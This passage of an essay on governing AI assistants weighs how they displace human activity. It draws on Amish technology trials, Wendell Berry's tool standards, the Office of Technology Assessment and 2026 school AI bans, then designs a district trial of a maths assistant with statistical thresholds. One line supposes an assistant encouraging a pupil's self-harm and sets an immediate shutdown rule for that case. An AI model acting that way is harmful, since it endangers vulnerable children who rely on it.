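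OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's, is one partial exception because it covers manipulation that undermines democratic processes. But that wouldn't include a voter who stops reading the local paper because an assistant answers her questions, since she hasn't been manipulated. An organisation assessing fundamental rights in the EU could include some displacement, because education and work are among those rights, but it could also fill in the form without mentioning either.

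Anthropic's threshold for replacing its own researchers is the oddest exception, since that would be displacement in the strictest sense. But the company is worried about how fast AI would then improve, not about the researchers. A model that replaced every translator in the country wouldn't cross any of Anthropic's thresholds by doing so.

Developers have a fair excuse for the gap. They can test in a laboratory whether a model finds security flaws, but not whether neighbours will stop ringing each other, because that depends on the neighbourhood. Displacement has to be judged where it happens, and the schools, newspapers and families who could see it rarely have a procedure for doing so.

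### A telephone in the shed

Amish churches do have such a procedure. In *Amish Technology* (2007), Jameson Wetmore describes how they judge a device by what it would do to their community, often after letting some members try it. A church district typically has a few dozen families who live close together, so everybody can see what happens during the trial. Twice a year, before communion, the members review their rules and settle disagreements about them.

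Amish districts can accept a device, reject it or limit it. Many don't allow a telephone in the house, where it could interrupt meals and replace visits, but they let several families share one in a shed by the road. Members may ride in a hired car but not own one, because car owners could live far apart and still come to church. Sharing a telephone in a shed lets members call a doctor but discourages idle chat, and nobody has to decide whether telephones are good in general.

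The procedure sets no numerical threshold. A district needs enough agreement for its members to take communion together, and someone who won't give up a forbidden device can face church discipline. In effect, the members answer two of Griffin's questions at once, because they share an idea of a good life and are themselves the "we" who gain or lose.

That agreement is hard to copy, because the Amish share a faith and a member who disagrees may have to give way or leave. Wetmore also finds that some rules help keep the Amish visibly distinct from their neighbors, which would be a poor reason for a public school to refuse a technology. But a school could borrow the trial, the fixed review date and the habit of considering limits on use before choosing between yes and no.

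### Berry's standards

The Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry set himself nine standards for new tools in his 1987 essay *Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer*. A new tool should be cheaper than the one it replaces, no larger and clearly better at the work, and it should use less energy. An ordinary person with the right equipment should be able to repair it, and it should come from a small local shop. The last standard is that it should not "replace or disrupt anything good that already exists", including family and community relationships.

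Berry's ninth standard is a plain rule against displacement, but it is too strict because it gives no weight to what the new tool adds. A tool that would do great good could be rejected for displacing something of minor value. His own practice was less strict, since he wrote by hand but his wife typed the result on a 1956 typewriter. After *Harper's* reprinted the essay, one reader joked that Berry's wife was his substitute for a computer. The reader had identified a real problem with letting one person apply the test, since someone else in the house may bear the loss.

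Requiring a new tool to be clearly better is more useful, because it puts the burden of proof on the people proposing the tool. A company selling an assistant to schools would prefer that critics had to prove harm.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995 the United States Congress had an office, the Office of Technology Assessment, for judging gains and losses across a whole society. Its founding law required it to give early warning of a technology's "probable beneficial and adverse impacts". Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it, and its staff and outside advisers wrote roughly 750 studies. These included *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), about employers who monitor workers by computer, and *Power On!* (1988), about computers in schools.

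The office set no thresholds and made no decisions. It usually laid out several options without recommending one, and Congress could ignore them all. It probably needed this restraint to keep support from both parties, but a new Republican majority still cut off its funding in 1995. Critics also thought the office was too slow. A study of AI assistants that took 18 months would describe models that most people no longer used. It could still be valuable on slower changes, such as the loss of reporters or entry-level jobs, which nobody else is responsible for totaling.

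### Two school bans

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York barred pupils up to the end of eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from using it for the 2026–27 school year, according to the city's announcement, reproduced in Hetzscholdt's *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced* (2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 children. No pupil may use companion chatbots at school. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five small pilots, and a coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts will assess the results and publish recommendations. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

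Like Amish rules on technology, New York's school AI ban allows some uses and forbids others. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that pupils with disabilities and those learning English can keep their assistive technology. According to *No AI until high school* (Taitt), teachers may use approved tools to plan lessons and translate documents, but not to mark work or counsel pupils in crisis. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits campaigning parents with forcing the decision.

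The city will find it hard to learn much from the ban. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools used. Without that data, the coalition can't easily say what the ban changed. The ban also covered all the younger grades at the same time, so no New York school with 12-year-olds can serve as a comparison, and the pilots are in high schools. The coalition apparently gets to decide what result would justify ending the ban.

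### One district's decision

Suppose a smaller district has 40 middle schools with about 100 seventh-graders each, and its elected board is deciding whether these pupils may use an assistant. The board should first choose a specific use, because "an assistant" covers too many. In this example, it picks mathematics practice in class, with a tool that gives hints written by the district's teachers, and excludes essays and homework.

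The main indicator is a test in May that pupils take without the assistant, since the Turkish pupils did well in practice sessions and then badly in the exam. On some questions, pupils explain in writing why an answer is wrong. The same pupils take a similar test in September, which measures what they retained over the summer. In both months the district also asks them how often they go to a classmate or a teacher for help with mathematics.

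A lottery picks 20 schools to start using the assistant in January, and the other 20 carry on without it. The trial compares whole schools because a teacher might change how she teaches everyone in the class, including pupils who hardly use the assistant. Pupils in the other schools will still use chatbots at home, but the trial remains useful because the board can't control home use and only needs to know what effect permitting the assistant has on top of it.

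Suppose the board will tolerate a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil down to about the 46th percentile. Suppose also that a typical school's average differs by 0.19 standard deviations from what last year's scores would predict, for reasons unrelated to AI. The difference between two groups of 20 schools then has a standard error of 0.19 × √(2/20), or about 0.06, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.12. For the board to be confident that the true loss is no bigger than 0.1, the measured result must be a gain of at least 0.02, so a result of zero would fail. With 40 schools in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.08, and zero would pass.

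A board that agreed with Berry would want to be confident of a real improvement, so it would need to see a gain of about 0.12 in the 40 schools. The two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same data, and statistics can't settle the disagreement because it is about who has the burden of proof.

Permission ends in June. The board meets in October, when it has both sets of results, and the assistant comes back only if a majority votes for it. Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, and a default of "off" is much easier than organising a withdrawal. This default works only if the schools keep their textbooks and the teachers keep some lessons that don't need the assistant. The contract also has to let the district leave without a penalty and require the company to delete pupils' records, since a company's accounts can be sold in a bankruptcy, as Character.AI's users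 found.

The district needs a separate rule for rare disasters because an average can't reveal them. Under that rule, a single confirmed case of the assistant encouraging self-harm is enough for the superintendent to switch it off in every school that day.

| Griffin's question | What the district checks | Threshold | Who decides and what follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What are the moral implications of the bargain? | Whether families can refuse, and whether anyone is seriously hurt | Pupils who refuse get the same lessons and marks; one confirmed serious harm is too many | The superintendent fixes the first at once, or switches the assistant off |
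| Are the consequences more humanistic or antihumanistic? | Mathematics and written reasoning without the assistant, in May and September | The data must rule out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations | The assistant stays off if either test fails |
| | How many pupils ask a person for help each week | A fall of 10 percentage points compared with the other schools | The board holds a public hearing before it votes |
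| Does society gain more than it loses? | Results for the weakest quarter of pupils, teachers' hours, and what the money would otherwise have bought | No fixed number; the weakest pupils' results appear separately | The board votes in public and gives its reasons |

The bottom row is the weakest because it reduces "society" to one district. The board can see that paying for the assistant means two fewer human tutors, but it can't see how its contract affects jobs elsewhere or the next model the company builds. Assessing those effects is a job for a state, a national legislature or a body like the Office of Technology Assessment.

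A small district can't repeat the trial on its own. A district with four middle schools would have a margin of error of about 0.37, which is larger than most effects found so far. It would have to join other districts or rely on their results. New York has more than enough schools to run such a trial by itself, and could still do so when the ban ends.

### What the board still has to judge

Suppose the October results show a gain of 0.15 in mathematics. The share of pupils who ask a classmate or teacher for help each week has dropped from 60% to 46% in the schools with the assistant and has not changed in the others. The mathematics gain passes even Berry's test, and the 14-point drop triggers a public hearing.

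At the hearing, one mother says that her son was too embarrassed to put up his hand and has finally learned fractions. A teacher says that the children who used to explain fractions to him were learning patience, and that she considers teaching patience part of her job. Both may be right about the facts. More data might show whether the lost conversations were useful, but not how many of them a gain in fractions is worth. The Amish could settle the question by considering the purpose of their church, but the families in this district don't agree on what a school is for.

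The board also made some judgements before it collected any data. It chose mathematics, partly because mathematics is easy to test, and decided that a loss of 0.1 was tolerable but 0.2 wasn't. Such judgements are unavoidable, and it is better for elected people to make them in public before the results come in, because a board that has seen the results can choose a threshold that gives the answer it wants.

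A threshold can also do harm, as Postman thought standardised tests had done in American schools. If the assistant's future depends on one mathematics test, the company will tune its hints to the test, and teachers who like the assistant may tune their lessons to it too. The district can change the test questions every year and have outsiders write them. It can also ask a few teachers to describe in prose what has changed in their classrooms, although the board would then have to read and interpret their accounts.
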